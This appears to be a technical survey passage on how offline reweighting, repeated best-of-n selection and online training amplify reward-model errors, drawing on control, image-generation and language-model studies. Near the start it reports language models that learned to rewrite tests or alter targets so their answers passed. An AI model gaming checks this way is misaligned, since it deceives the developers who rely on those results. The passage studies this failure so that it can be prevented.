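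There is better evidence on the related question of how online training affects faults inherited from an offline phase. Li and colleagues describe the literature as split. In one study they cite, checker errors of up to 20% left performance within one point of training with a clean checker, and another suggests that most of a trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model already wrote. Other studies found that online training made such faults much more common.

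In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found strong amplification in a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. The model must combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one program file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the problem or rewriting the test to accept anything. The proxy reward is passing the test, which is a program with a few definite loopholes, unlike a learned reward model, which has many small errors.

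For the offline phase, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. They had not asked o4-mini to cheat, but about 1.2% of the solutions they kept did. The filter couldn't remove these because they passed the test. It also discarded so few solutions that it could raise the share of cheating ones by at most about 3% in relative terms. After five passes of training on this dataset, the models almost never cheated.

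Online reinforcement learning on the same proxy then led the models to begin exploiting the test within 100 steps. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in more than 96% of their final test answers. Their true performance fell as cheating spread, because they stopped solving problems that they could solve. Exact selection from the responses of the fine-tuned starting model could not have raised cheating this much. If that model solved half the problems honestly and cheated on 1.2%, keeping only the passing responses would raise cheating to about 2.3%.

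In earlier online training without the offline phase, only two of the eight models learned to cheat, and neither was one of the two Qwen models above. The examples from o4-mini therefore taught the Qwen models a habit that online training amplified. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model trained only online changed the target number instead.

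After the same training, however, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model barely cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues then increased the share of cheating examples while keeping the dataset at 2,000 solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a cheating rate of around 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, and got there sooner with larger shares. A Qwen model of the same size settled at about 19% with a 5% share and around 50% with larger shares.

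The contrast between the two phases is good evidence that one round of mild offline selection exploits a flawed reward far less than extended online training does. However, Khalifa and colleagues never pushed offline selection as hard as online training, so the comparison isn't at equal strength. The contrast also shows that a low rate of exploitation after the offline phase is not a reliable sign of safety later, since the habit was too rare to notice in the fine-tuned models but emerged during online training against the same proxy.

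When Khalifa and colleagues instead removed every cheating solution before the offline phase, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly ever cheated during the same online training. It solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried. Stricter instructions not to edit the tests also suppressed cheating, but true performance collapsed. Subtracting reward for detected cheating worked better, but it requires running a detector throughout online training. Removing the cheating solutions requires checking the true reward only once, on a fixed set of responses. This is easy for arithmetic, where a program can verify each answer, but hard for open-ended answers, where developers rely on a learned reward because they have no such program.

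## What have control tasks shown about training offline on wrong rewards?

A program can compute the true reward exactly in simulated robot tasks, as in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, so researchers can train a controller on a deliberately wrong reward and measure how much its performance suffers. Most of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated control tasks. Its best-known datasets come from three bodies that must run forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". The recordings come from random, middling ("medium") and expert controllers, or from mixtures. D4RL rescales scores so that a random controller gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

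Control tasks add a complication, because an action can pay off or cause a fall many steps later. Most methods therefore train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward Q(s,a) of taking action a in situation s. The critic learns largely from its own estimates:

Q(s,a) ≈ r(s,a) + γ·Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount factor, often 0.99. A controller can exploit the critic's errors even when every recorded reward is correct. These errors add up over time, so with γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.1 at every step becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

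### Zeroed and negated rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every recorded reward with zero or a constant. On many D4RL datasets, the resulting controllers did about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better. An earlier version of the study, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), explains this for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Park and colleagues also tested. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1, so AWR becomes plain imitation, which already scores well when the data come from an expert. On more varied data, such as recordings of an agent travelling to random places in a maze, removing the rewards made results much worse.

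Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with about 16,000 training runs. They compared five algorithms on true, zero, random and negated rewards. One of the five, ATAC, is explicitly pessimistic because it assumes low values for actions that the data don't cover. Another, IQL, which Snell and colleagues adapted to language as ILQL, trains its controller by advantage weighting. The table gives scores on four of the 15 D4RL datasets.

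| Dataset | Plain imitation | ATAC, true | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated | IQL, true | IQL, zero | IQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 37.9 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.8 | 110.9 | 108.4 | 108.3 |

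On the medium hopper data, ATAC did better with negated rewards than with true ones. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average before the hopper fell, while ATAC's controller stayed upright for 998 of a possible 1,000. On the expert walker data, changing the reward made almost no difference to either method's results.

The half-cheetah result is the most informative one for reward weighting. The dataset mixes recordings of a medium and an expert controller. IQL trained with negated rewards scored 37.9, while the medium controller's recordings alone average 40.7. So the wrong reward made IQL favour the worse recordings but did not produce behaviour much worse than the behaviour in them, which is roughly what one would expect from the support argument. The true reward is mostly forward speed, so an online agent trained on its negation would presumably learn to run backwards and score below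 zero. Li, Misra and colleagues did not train online agents for comparison.

The wrong rewards can't be the main cause of IQL's low scores on the hopper's medium-replay data. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the recorded moments at which the robot fell, and after that deletion IQL scored only 6.1 even with the true rewards. ATAC still scored 99.4 with the true rewards after the same deletion, so its drop to 65.7 and 48.1 comes from the wrong rewards. The researchers also tuned four of the algorithms separately for each kind of reward, using the true score to pick the best settings. A developer who had only the wrong reward couldn't do that, so the good results on wrong rewards are somewhat optimistic.

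### Why the wrong reward sometimes doesn't matter

Li, Misra and colleagues trace this robustness to pessimism and how people collect data. A pessimistic method treats leaving the data as worse than anything inside it, so it favours actions that keep the controller in familiar situations for a long time, which they call a "survival instinct". Formally, the method approximately maximises the given reward subject to the controller staying within the support of the data.

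One example is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings end early if they touch the lava and run to the end if they reach the key. A pessimistic method therefore learns to reach the key even from zero, random or negated rewards, because that is the best way to stay within the data. Plain imitation fails because it also copies the bad recordings.

The hopper data have the same bias, since a recording ends when the robot falls. Under negated rewards the robot loses points at each step, so falling early would be attractive if it ended the penalties. A sufficiently pessimistic critic gives falling a lower value than continuing to take them.

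They prove that the trained controller is close to optimal on the true reward if the method is pessimistic enough and if every controller that nearly satisfies the constraint while doing well on the wrong reward is also close to optimal on the true one. Expert data meet the second condition because the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert. The proof does not cover how hard it is to find such a controller with a real network.

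The condition failed where the data offered several ways to survive. Every half-cheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying within the data doesn't favour running well. The hopper's medium-replay data came from many different controllers, with many ways to stay upright. A wider dataset gives a method more behaviour to choose from, which is useful if the reward is right but allows more bad choices if it is wrong.

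The experimenters also created some of the bias by changing the simulator for 15 robot-arm tasks so that a recording ended in success when the arm reached its goal. In the original version, all recordings have the same length and the bias generally disappears. IQL was still sensitive to the reward on some of the altered tasks. On a peg-insertion task, it succeeded 60% of the time with true rewards, 61% with zero rewards and 11% with negated rewards, while plain imitation succeeded 58% of the time.

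If wrong rewards barely affect a method, right ones may not help it much either. The Decision Transformer, another of the five algorithms, works like the reward-conditioned training that Hu and colleagues tried on a language model. On the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, it scored 78.3 with negated rewards and 78.8 with true ones. IQL scored 94.8 with true rewards, so the Decision Transformer, though apparently safe, missed 16 points that a correct reward could have provided. Li, Misra and colleagues add that a dataset's bias can run against the developers' wishes, in which case even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

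They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. Plain fine-tuning serves as this control for reward weighting on language models, and it accounted for most of the improvement in Baheti and colleagues' experiment.

The same reasoning suggests removing harmful behaviour from the data before training. On a benchmark that records safety violations, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every step with a violation, then ran ATAC and PSPI, another explicitly pessimistic algorithm, without a safety penalty. They report performance comparable to the best specialised methods. But on the tasks involving driving in circles, both algorithms exceeded the safety limit by a factor of 2.4 to 6, so deleting bad steps did not guarantee safe behaviour.

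### One step of improvement or several

Those experiments put the error in the reward, but a critic trained on correct rewards also makes errors. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested whether repeatedly training a controller against the critic makes the critic's errors worse. Their one-step method trains a critic to estimate the value of the controller that made the recordings, improves on that controller once, and stops. The multi-step method continues by training the critic to evaluate the improved controller using the same recordings, improving the controller again, and repeating. An iterative version alternates tiny updates to the critic and the controller.

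The researchers used the same KL penalty for all three versions and picked the best of six penalty strengths for each.

| Dataset | One step | Several steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

The one-step version did clearly better than the iterative version on the medium data but worse on the random half-cheetah data. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty, whereas the iterative version often improved for a while before its performance collapsed. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, independently found that a method with a single evaluation was competitive on part of D4RL.

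One-step training with exponential weighting had more mixed results. It scored 94.1 on the hopper's medium-replay data, against 48.6 for the best published iterative method, but it beat the published scores on only 6 of 16 datasets. The comparison is demanding because each published score is the best of several methods.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to what they call iterative error exploitation. Suppose the critic makes an error ε(s,a) at each step, and the error depends mainly on the dataset, not on the controller being evaluated. The critic's estimate for a controller π is then

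Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + E[ε(s₀,a₀) + γ·ε(s₁,a₁) + γ²·ε(s₂,a₂) + …]

where the average is over what happens when π takes over after action a in situation s. The errors act like an extra reward. Each improvement moves the controller towards actions where ε is high, and the next evaluation spreads those overestimates to the situations that lead there. Since errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, the controller also moves further from the recordings.

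One demonstration uses a grid with one good square, worth exactly 1, and many bad squares with random rewards (mean −0.5, standard deviation 1). The dataset has 100 recordings of 100 steps each. A bad square visited only once has a 6.7% chance of appearing better than the good one, so with many such squares, some almost certainly will. The first improvement moves the controller mostly towards the good square. Later improvements also move it towards overrated bad squares, because every evaluation reuses the same lucky rewards. In the illustrated run, the controller was best after one improvement.

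Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested whether reusing the data matters on the half-cheetah by training fresh critics on independent recordings to evaluate the same controllers. The fresh critics still made larger squared errors as the controllers moved away from the data, but unlike the reused critic, they did not systematically overestimate. So distance from the data causes errors in general, while reusing the data biases the errors in favour of the controller that training has selected.

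Several steps can still be better than one when the dataset covers many actions well, because the errors are smaller and repeated evaluation spreads correct information about distant rewards. In a mixture of random and medium half-cheetah recordings, a small share of medium recordings was enough to make one step better.

### Several small steps

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) is more favourable to repeated improvement. It starts from TD3+BC, which is much like the DDPG+BC method that Park and colleagues tested. TD3+BC penalises a controller for straying from the recorded actions, and a larger value of a number T weakens that penalty. The paper's version divides T among several controllers. The first stays close to the recorded actions, and each later one stays close to the controller before it.

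With T up to 1.5, one controller and a chain of four scored about the same on nine D4RL datasets, but with T between 1.5 and 40, the chain did much better. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of four runs fell below 20 in 53.7% of the combinations of dataset and T with TD3+BC, and in 25.0% with the chain.

This is consistent with the earlier result because the two papers repeat different things. In Choi and colleagues' chain, all four controllers share one critic, and only the first controller's actions enter the critic's training. Later controllers can exploit the critic's errors but can't feed them back into its training. The first controller's penalty is also four times as strong as TD3+BC's at the same T, so the critic relies less on unfamiliar actions.

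Moving the reference point doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Choi and colleagues kept every later controller close to the first one instead of to its immediate predecessor, the average score was 0.73 points higher, well within the uncertainty. The chain's advantage is also smaller when developers can choose T well. When Choi and colleagues selected T on two of the robots and tested on the third, the chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8, but the chain did worse on the half-cheetah.

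Other chains began with advantage weighting and used IQL's critic, which learns only from recorded actions. On expert data for the hopper and the half-cheetah, the weighted controller scored well at T = 1.5, but the longer chains collapsed. Longer chains helped on the hopper's medium-replay data. Later controllers in these chains sample their own actions and are trained to raise the critic's estimate of them, with a penalty for distance from the previous controller, instead of copying weighted recordings. Expert recordings cover few actions, so the critic probably had little basis for judging the others. The collapse is therefore evidence that training only on recorded actions helps, but it doesn't test repeated weighting, because the number of stages and the training loss changed together.

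### What carries over to language models

Most reward weighting for language models has no critic. The reward model scores a complete response, and the score goes directly into the weight. An overestimate can't spread backwards from step to step the way it does in the grid, but it can still affect other prompts through shared parameters. ILQL is an exception because it estimates a value for each token. A-LoL resembles the one-step method because it evaluates only the starting model.

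Reward weighting also has no survival instinct. If the scores are negated, it favours the responses that the reward model considers worst. The remaining protection is the quality of the dataset. If the policy fits the weighted data exactly, its average true reward on a prompt can't fall below that of the worst collected response, whatever the scores. When every collected response is good, a wrong reward can do little harm, as on the expert walker data, but reward weighting also has little room to improve on the data.

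The control literature often treats exploitation as a problem of offline training, whereas the claim about language models is that offline training limits it. Goo and Niekum explain that an online agent tries an action it has overrated, receives the real reward, and corrects its estimate, while an offline agent never gets that correction. A language model trained online against a frozen reward model doesn't get it either, because trying an overrated response returns the same wrong score. The closer parallel in control is therefore repeated improvement against the same errors. The same applies to repeated rounds of resampling with a frozen reward model, even though each round is only weighted fine-tuning.

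Training that stays within the data at each step can also produce a whole sequence of behaviour that isn't in the data. Shin and colleagues recorded a simulated robot moving between random points, learned a reward from human preferences for counter-clockwise laps, and trained the robot offline on that reward. The trained robot circled indefinitely by joining pieces of different recordings, although no recording contained a complete lap. People wanted this behaviour, but a flawed reward could lead to an unwanted one in the same way. An exact weighted fit to whole responses can't join pieces like this, but ILQL could in principle combine parts of collected responses into a new one.

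## What happens to the limit when reweighting is repeated?

The caps on the density ratio and the KL divergence apply to one weighted fit to one dataset. Developers often make several passes over the same data, or generate a new dataset with the fine-tuned model and repeat the process. Extra passes over the same responses and weights have the same target distribution, even if training restarts from the fine-tuned model, so the caps still hold. But each round of new data sampled from the fine-tuned model loosens the caps.

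### Resampling multiplies the weights

Resampling changes the target, because the new responses come from a model that has already shifted. Let π₀ be the starting model. In each round, developers sample many responses from the current model, weight them by exp(r̂/β), and fit the next model to them exactly. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r̂/β). The second uses π₁ as its data distribution:

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r̂/β) ∝ π₀ exp(2r̂/β)

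Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ exp(k·r̂/β)

Repeating the reweighting for k rounds at temperature β gives the same distribution that a single round would reach at temperature β/k. In the three-answer example, where the reward model badly overrates 1% of the answers, one round at β = 1 raises the mean true reward from 0.59 to 0.64, and a second round lowers it to 0.05.

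Repetition also breaks the equivalence between weighting at temperature β and online training with a KL penalty of strength β. The online run stays at the solution it shares with one round of weighting, however long it continues, because its penalty is relative to a fixed reference model. With repeated weighting, the penalty is in effect relative to the previous round's model, so ten rounds at β end where an online run would end with a penalty of β/10. A method that uses only supervised fine-tuning can therefore exploit a reward model more than an online run with a KL penalty does.

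The density-ratio cap compounds in the same way. If no round can make a response more than c times as common, k rounds can make it up to cᵏ times as common. Keeping the top tenth of responses in each round gives c = 10, so invented citations that appear in 0.1% of answers could appear in 1% after one round, 10% after two and 100% after three.

Filtering at a fixed score is an exception because its weights are 0 and 1, which don't change when multiplied by themselves. If developers keep every response that scores at least 1, an exactly fitted model produces only responses that pass, so filtering its output at the same score removes nothing. Keeping the top tenth of each new batch does compound, because the passing score rises every round. In practice, a fixed score reduces the compounding but may not remove it, since a real network fits its data imperfectly and can drift among the responses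 that pass.

Developers who track only the change from one round to the next will underestimate how far the model has moved in total. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one round at temperature β moves the model 1/(2β²) nats of KL divergence, and k rounds move it k²/(2β²) nats from the start. At β = 2, each of four rounds moves the model 0.125 nats from the one before, which adds up to 0.5 nats, but the model ends up 2 nats from the start. Gao and colleagues also measured quadratic growth for PPO without a KL penalty.

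Some methods deliberately use this equivalence to split one large reweighting into many small ones. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with 20 to 200 steps and recovers the correct distribution in a two-dimensional test with a known answer. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) explains that the weights in one large reweighting vary so much that the model ends up producing only a few kinds of output. For normally distributed scores, a single round at β = 0.5 leaves an effective sample size of 2% of the dataset. Four rounds at β = 2 reach the same distribution, and each round keeps 78%.

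Small steps remove the noise that comes from relying on a few examples, but they leave the reward model's errors in place. They also remove a warning sign, because no single round looks extreme enough to produce the tiny effective sample size that shows a handful of responses dominates the training. The quantity to watch is the total selection strength, k/β.

### Repeated best-of-n

The effect of best-of-n compounds exponentially when it is repeated. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Best-of-n returns a response at or below that score only if all n draws score that low, which has probability uⁿ. If developers fine-tune a model to reproduce the selected responses exactly, a second round draws n responses from this new distribution, and the probability becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²). After k rounds it is u^(nᵏ), the same as for one round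 of best-of-nᵏ.

Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore select as strongly as best-of-1024. The usual formula for divergence from the starting model, which Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, gives 0.64 nats after one round and 5.93 after five. Best-of-1024 needs 1,024 responses per prompt, but five rounds of best-of-4 need only 20. The number of responses that can be sampled limits selection in a single round, and resampling after each round removes that limit. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 was the best setting, but three rounds of it are equivalent to best-of-64, where the mean true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.05.

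*BOND* (Sessa et al., 2024) presents a training method built on this equivalence. Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned a summarisation model to imitate best-of-n, using a reward model that judges whether a summary follows from the article. When the target stayed fixed at best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the learned reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. When they kept n at 2 or 4 but periodically replaced the comparison model with the current one, the learned reward kept rising. Both versions earned about the same reward at equal KL divergence, so repetition was no more efficient, and it had no built-in stopping point. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n causes overoptimization, yet the repeated version reaches the equivalent of any n if it runs long enough. They tracked only the learned reward in these summarisation tests, so the results can't show where the true reward would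 have started to fall.

Google DeepMind used a later version of the method to train its open Gemma 1.1 models. This version's optional KL penalty is measured from a comparison model that follows the trained one, so it slows the drift without limiting the total distance. In the company's tests, the divergence from the starting model grew steadily throughout training, as the formula predicts, since log nᵏ = k log n. The method isn't pure reward weighting, because its loss combines supervised fine-tuning on the selected response with a reinforcement-learning term.

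Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n resists reward hacking better than methods that use the size of the score, because it depends only on how responses rank. Overrating a response by 300 points does no more damage than overrating it by 3 if both errors would rank it first. This protects a single round against extreme scores, but after enough rounds the policy still concentrates on the top-ranked response.

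### How new responses enter the data

These derivations assume unlimited samples in every round. With a finite dataset and an exact fit, the fitted model could only repeat the N responses it was trained on, so the log N limit would hold for every later round, even though resampling would still multiply the weights of those responses. Real networks don't fit exactly, so the compounding can also reach responses outside the original N. A fine-tuned model keeps much of the starting model's probability for uncollected responses and raises the probability of those that resemble the selected ones.

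Suppose one response in a million has a feature that the reward model badly overrates. A dataset of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of containing one. If the feature tends to accompany traits that get high weights, such as a confident tone, training may make it ten times as common even if the dataset contains no example of it. The chance that the next dataset contains one is then about 10%, and after another round like this it is 63%. Once one appears, its inflated score gives it a large weight in training.

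The same process also finds good responses that the first dataset lacked. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) sample from the fine-tuned model because training on a fixed dataset may never reach the best outputs.

Resampling also makes earlier measurements of the reward model's error out of date. The χ² bound depends on that error under the current data distribution, which now comes from the previous round's model, so developers would need new human judgements in every round to keep using the bound.

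### Where repeated weighting ends

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, study an older form of the method for control tasks, in which each action's weight is the total reward that follows it, not an exponential of a score. One round changes the controller's action probabilities to

π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s)·Q_n(s,a)/V_n(s)

where Q_n(s,a) is the expected total reward after action a in situation s, and V_n(s) is the average of Q_n over the controller's own actions. An action that does better than average therefore becomes more common. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and that it rises in any situation where the controller still takes actions of different value. The process converges to the highest expected reward that any controller could achieve. With finitely many situations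 and actions, the remaining gap shrinks at least geometrically. For example, if two actions in a one-step task earn 1 and 0.9, the worse one loses a tenth of its relative probability every round and is 200 times rarer, relative to the better one, after about 50 rounds.

The proof requires an exact fit, positive rewards, and a starting controller that gives every action some probability. It also holds only for linear rescaling of the rewards, because an exponential can change which controller is best in tasks with many steps. This restriction matters less for language models, where the reward model scores a whole response once and the exponential keeps the ranking of responses.

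The theorem is reassuring if the reward is accurate. If the reward is r̂, repeated weighting converges to the responses that score highest under r̂, even when they do so because of an error. Language models give almost every string some probability, so the condition on the starting controller rules out very few errors. Under these ideal conditions, repeated weighting has the same limit as unpenalised online reinforcement learning.

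In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar loop that may arise unintentionally. Image generators such as Midjourney show users four images for a prompt, and the ones users pick can end up in the training data of later models. In the paper's model, the generator produces K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward behind the user's choices. The next generator trains on the picks. As K grows, each round approaches exponential weighting at β = 1, so t rounds match a KL-penalised optimum at β = 1/t. With a small K, selection is milder, because one round can make an output at most K times as common.

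They prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K−1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the starting model can produce and the variance is over the current model's outputs. The guaranteed gain is large when the outputs differ a lot in reward, and it shrinks as they become alike. In the limit, the variance reaches zero, and the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions as the starting model did. All other outputs disappear, however common or good they were.

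A related identity for exponential weighting shows what happens to the true reward along the way. Write s = k/β for the total selection strength. Differentiating the averages under π_k with respect to s gives

d E[r̂]/ds = Var(r̂) and d E[r]/ds = Cov(r, r̂)

where both right-hand sides are over the current model's responses. A variance is never negative, so the learned reward can only rise. The true reward rises only while higher-scoring responses tend to be better ones. Selection tends to weaken that relationship, because it first removes the bad responses that the reward model scores correctly and leaves the ones it overrates. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.20 in the original data and −0.18 after one round at β = 1, although the mean true reward is still above its starting value. A developer who had people judge a fresh sample of the new model's responses could therefore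 learn that another round would do harm before running it. Judgements on the original dataset would still show a positive relationship. The sample would have to be large enough to include the overrated responses.

### Mixing in reference data

Developers can keep the loop near its starting point by adding reference data to every round. Ferbach and colleagues use λ for the amount of curated data per unit of reference data, so curated data make up a share λ/(1+λ) of the training set. The reference data can be real examples or outputs of the initial model. If the initial model matches the reference distribution and λ < 1/(K−1), then after any number of rounds

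KL(π_t‖π_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K−1))

The condition on λ means that the curated share of the training data must be below 1/K. For example, if users choose among K = 4 outputs and λ = 1/6, one seventh of the data is curated. Then λ(K−1) = 1/2, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose the density ratio, an output's probability divided by its probability in the reference data, is at most C for every output. Selection multiplies an output's probability by at most K, so after mixing, the ratio is at most (1 + λKC)/(1 + λ). This bound equals C when C = 1/(1 − λ(K−1)), so a ratio that starts below this value stays below it. In the example C = 2, and the χ² bound limits the average reward error to √2 ε (about 1.4ε), where ε is the reward model's error on the reference data. Mixing in reference data therefore gives repeated reweighting the same kind of guarantee as a single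 round.

The guarantee also limits improvement, because good outputs can't become more than twice as common either. With best-of-30, the guarantee applies only if the curated share stays below about 3%. Above the threshold, the loop can amplify errors far more. Suppose 1% of the reference outputs share a fault that earns the highest score, selection always takes the top scorer, and λ = 1/2, so a third of the training data is curated. The fault settles at about 2% of the outputs with K = 2, which meets the condition, and at about 21% with K = 4, which doesn't. It can't take over completely, because two thirds of the training data are always reference outputs.

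Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, study another way of mixing, for repeated best-of-n on language models. They multiply distributions instead of adding reference data to the training set. In the simplest version, the next model is proportional to the best-of-n distribution to the power α, times the reference model to the power 1−α. They describe the end point as the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to produce the higher-scoring response. Mixing adds a KL penalty to the game for moving away from the reference model, and they prove that the process with mixing converges for any α between 0 and 1.

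Convergence doesn't mean that the model stays close to the reference. If ties are rare and each single response is improbable, and the current model behaves like best-of-m, then the next one behaves like best-of-m′ with

m′ = αnm + 1 − α

For n = 4 and α = 0.2, m settles at 4, so any number of rounds has the effect of one round. For α = 0.25 or more, m grows without limit and the model ends up producing only the top-scoring response. The threshold α = 1/n has the same form as Ferbach and colleagues' limit of 1/K on the curated share, so in both schemes the weight on selected outputs has to shrink as selection gets stronger.

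### Experiments with image generators

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes. They trained a generator on these images. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 new images, and they selected a fraction for retraining. The reward came from a separate image classifier that is right on 92% of test images.

When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image shows an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. The more informative test used the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely. This reward doesn't favour any class by design, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose every round, and the shares of the ten classes kept drifting apart. Three runs gave similar results. Small advantages are enough to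 cause this, because a class that gains 10% in relative frequency each round is 2.6 times as common after ten rounds.

Looking at individual images would not have revealed the problem, because precision, which measures how many generated images look like real ones, rose during the loop. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the whole set of generated images with the real photographs, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal class shares.

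With real photographs mixed in at λ = 1/2, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. At this λ, the KL guarantee holds only for K = 2, and the description of the experiment doesn't give K, so the result shows that mixing can work but doesn't confirm the bound. The classifier's preference for certain classes resembles a reward model's small bonus for length or tone, but the experiment used a small generator, ran for ten rounds, and had no separate "true" reward to compare with.

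Fan and colleagues study flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image by following a learned velocity at each step. They prove that the same compounding rule applies. Training on a fixed dataset with weights w produces the original distribution multiplied by w, while N rounds of resampling produce the original distribution multiplied by w^N. If one output has the highest reward, the model converges to that output alone.

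Fan and colleagues also found the loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, using a reward that scored how well an image matched its caption. Over repeated rounds, RAFT, the related ReFT, and their own method all reached high rewards but produced nearly identical images for the same prompt. *SIFR* (2026), which also concerns flow models, reports that plain repeated reward weighting fails in practice. It attributes the failure to this concentration on the highest-reward outputs and to the fact that positive weights never directly lower the probability of low-reward outputs.

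A KL penalty is expensive to compute for flow models, so Fan and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They derive an upper bound on it that depends on how much the velocities of the fine-tuned model differ from those of the original model. Adding the squared difference to the loss gives, after N rounds,

π_N(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(N·r̂(x)/β − c·(D₀(x) + … + D_{N−1}(x)))

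where D_n(x) is the average squared difference in velocity on the way to image x after n rounds, and c is the strength of the penalty. Because the reference model stays fixed, the penalty adds up over the rounds, as the reward does, and can offset it. A single penalty applied once would become negligible as N grows.

On handwritten digits, where the reward favoured even numbers, the penalty restored variety with little loss of reward. In a task that rewarded images for being easy to compress, strengthening the penalty lowered both the reward and the distance from the original model, so developers could choose how much reward to give up to stay closer to that model. The penalty also kept RAFT and ReFT from producing near-identical images on Stable Diffusion 3. Fan and colleagues judged the results by the reward, the distance and the images themselves, with no independent measure of true reward.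 Their experiments are good evidence that repeated weighting destroys variety and that a penalty tied to a fixed model preserves it, but they don't test how much the penalty reduces exploitation of the reward model's errors.

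## Do language models trained in repeated rounds of selection amplify reward-model errors?

Real language models don't fit the selected responses exactly, so only experiments can show how much repeated selection amplifies reward-model errors in practice. RAFT and ReST, the best-known methods that repeat selection and training, raised the learned reward far less than exact fitting in every round would have, but their results can't show how much of the gain came from exploiting those errors. Later experiments give clearer evidence because researchers planted an unwanted trait in a model and tracked it across rounds.

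### RAFT

Each round of RAFT samples K responses to each of 2,048 prompts from the current model, keeps the response to each prompt with the highest learned reward, and fine-tunes the current model on the selected responses for two passes. The reward model stays frozen throughout. Dong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter LaMA model that had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a public dataset of human comparisons. Their 3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the annotators on 75% of held-out pairs, so training could exploit its errors even if some of the disagreement is label noise. The learned reward levelled off after 15–18 rounds with K = 8 and after 10–12 with K = 32.

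The table compares the finished models on 4,608 new prompts. Dong and colleagues used perplexity to check fluency. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the responses that annotators preferred.

| Model | Learned reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

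If the model fit the selected responses exactly in each round, ten rounds at K = 32 would select as strongly as picking the best of 32¹⁰ responses, about 10¹⁵. After all its rounds, the trained model had an average learned reward of 2.29, below the 3.43 for the best of 32 responses from the starting model, which is the level one exact round would reach. Different prompts or sampling settings may explain some of this gap, but it is too large for them to be the likely explanation. A better explanation is that training used fewer than half of the prompts. Eighteen rounds of 2,048 cover at most 36,864 of the 82,147 available, so selection affected the model's answers to most prompts only through generalisation.

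A bias toward longer responses is a likely reward-model error here, since the preferred responses in the comparisons were 7% longer on average than the rejected ones. RAFT did not amplify this bias much. Without a KL penalty, the RAFT-trained models' responses were between 0% and 11% longer than the starting model's, depending on K and on how randomly the model sampled, while PPO's were 12% shorter.

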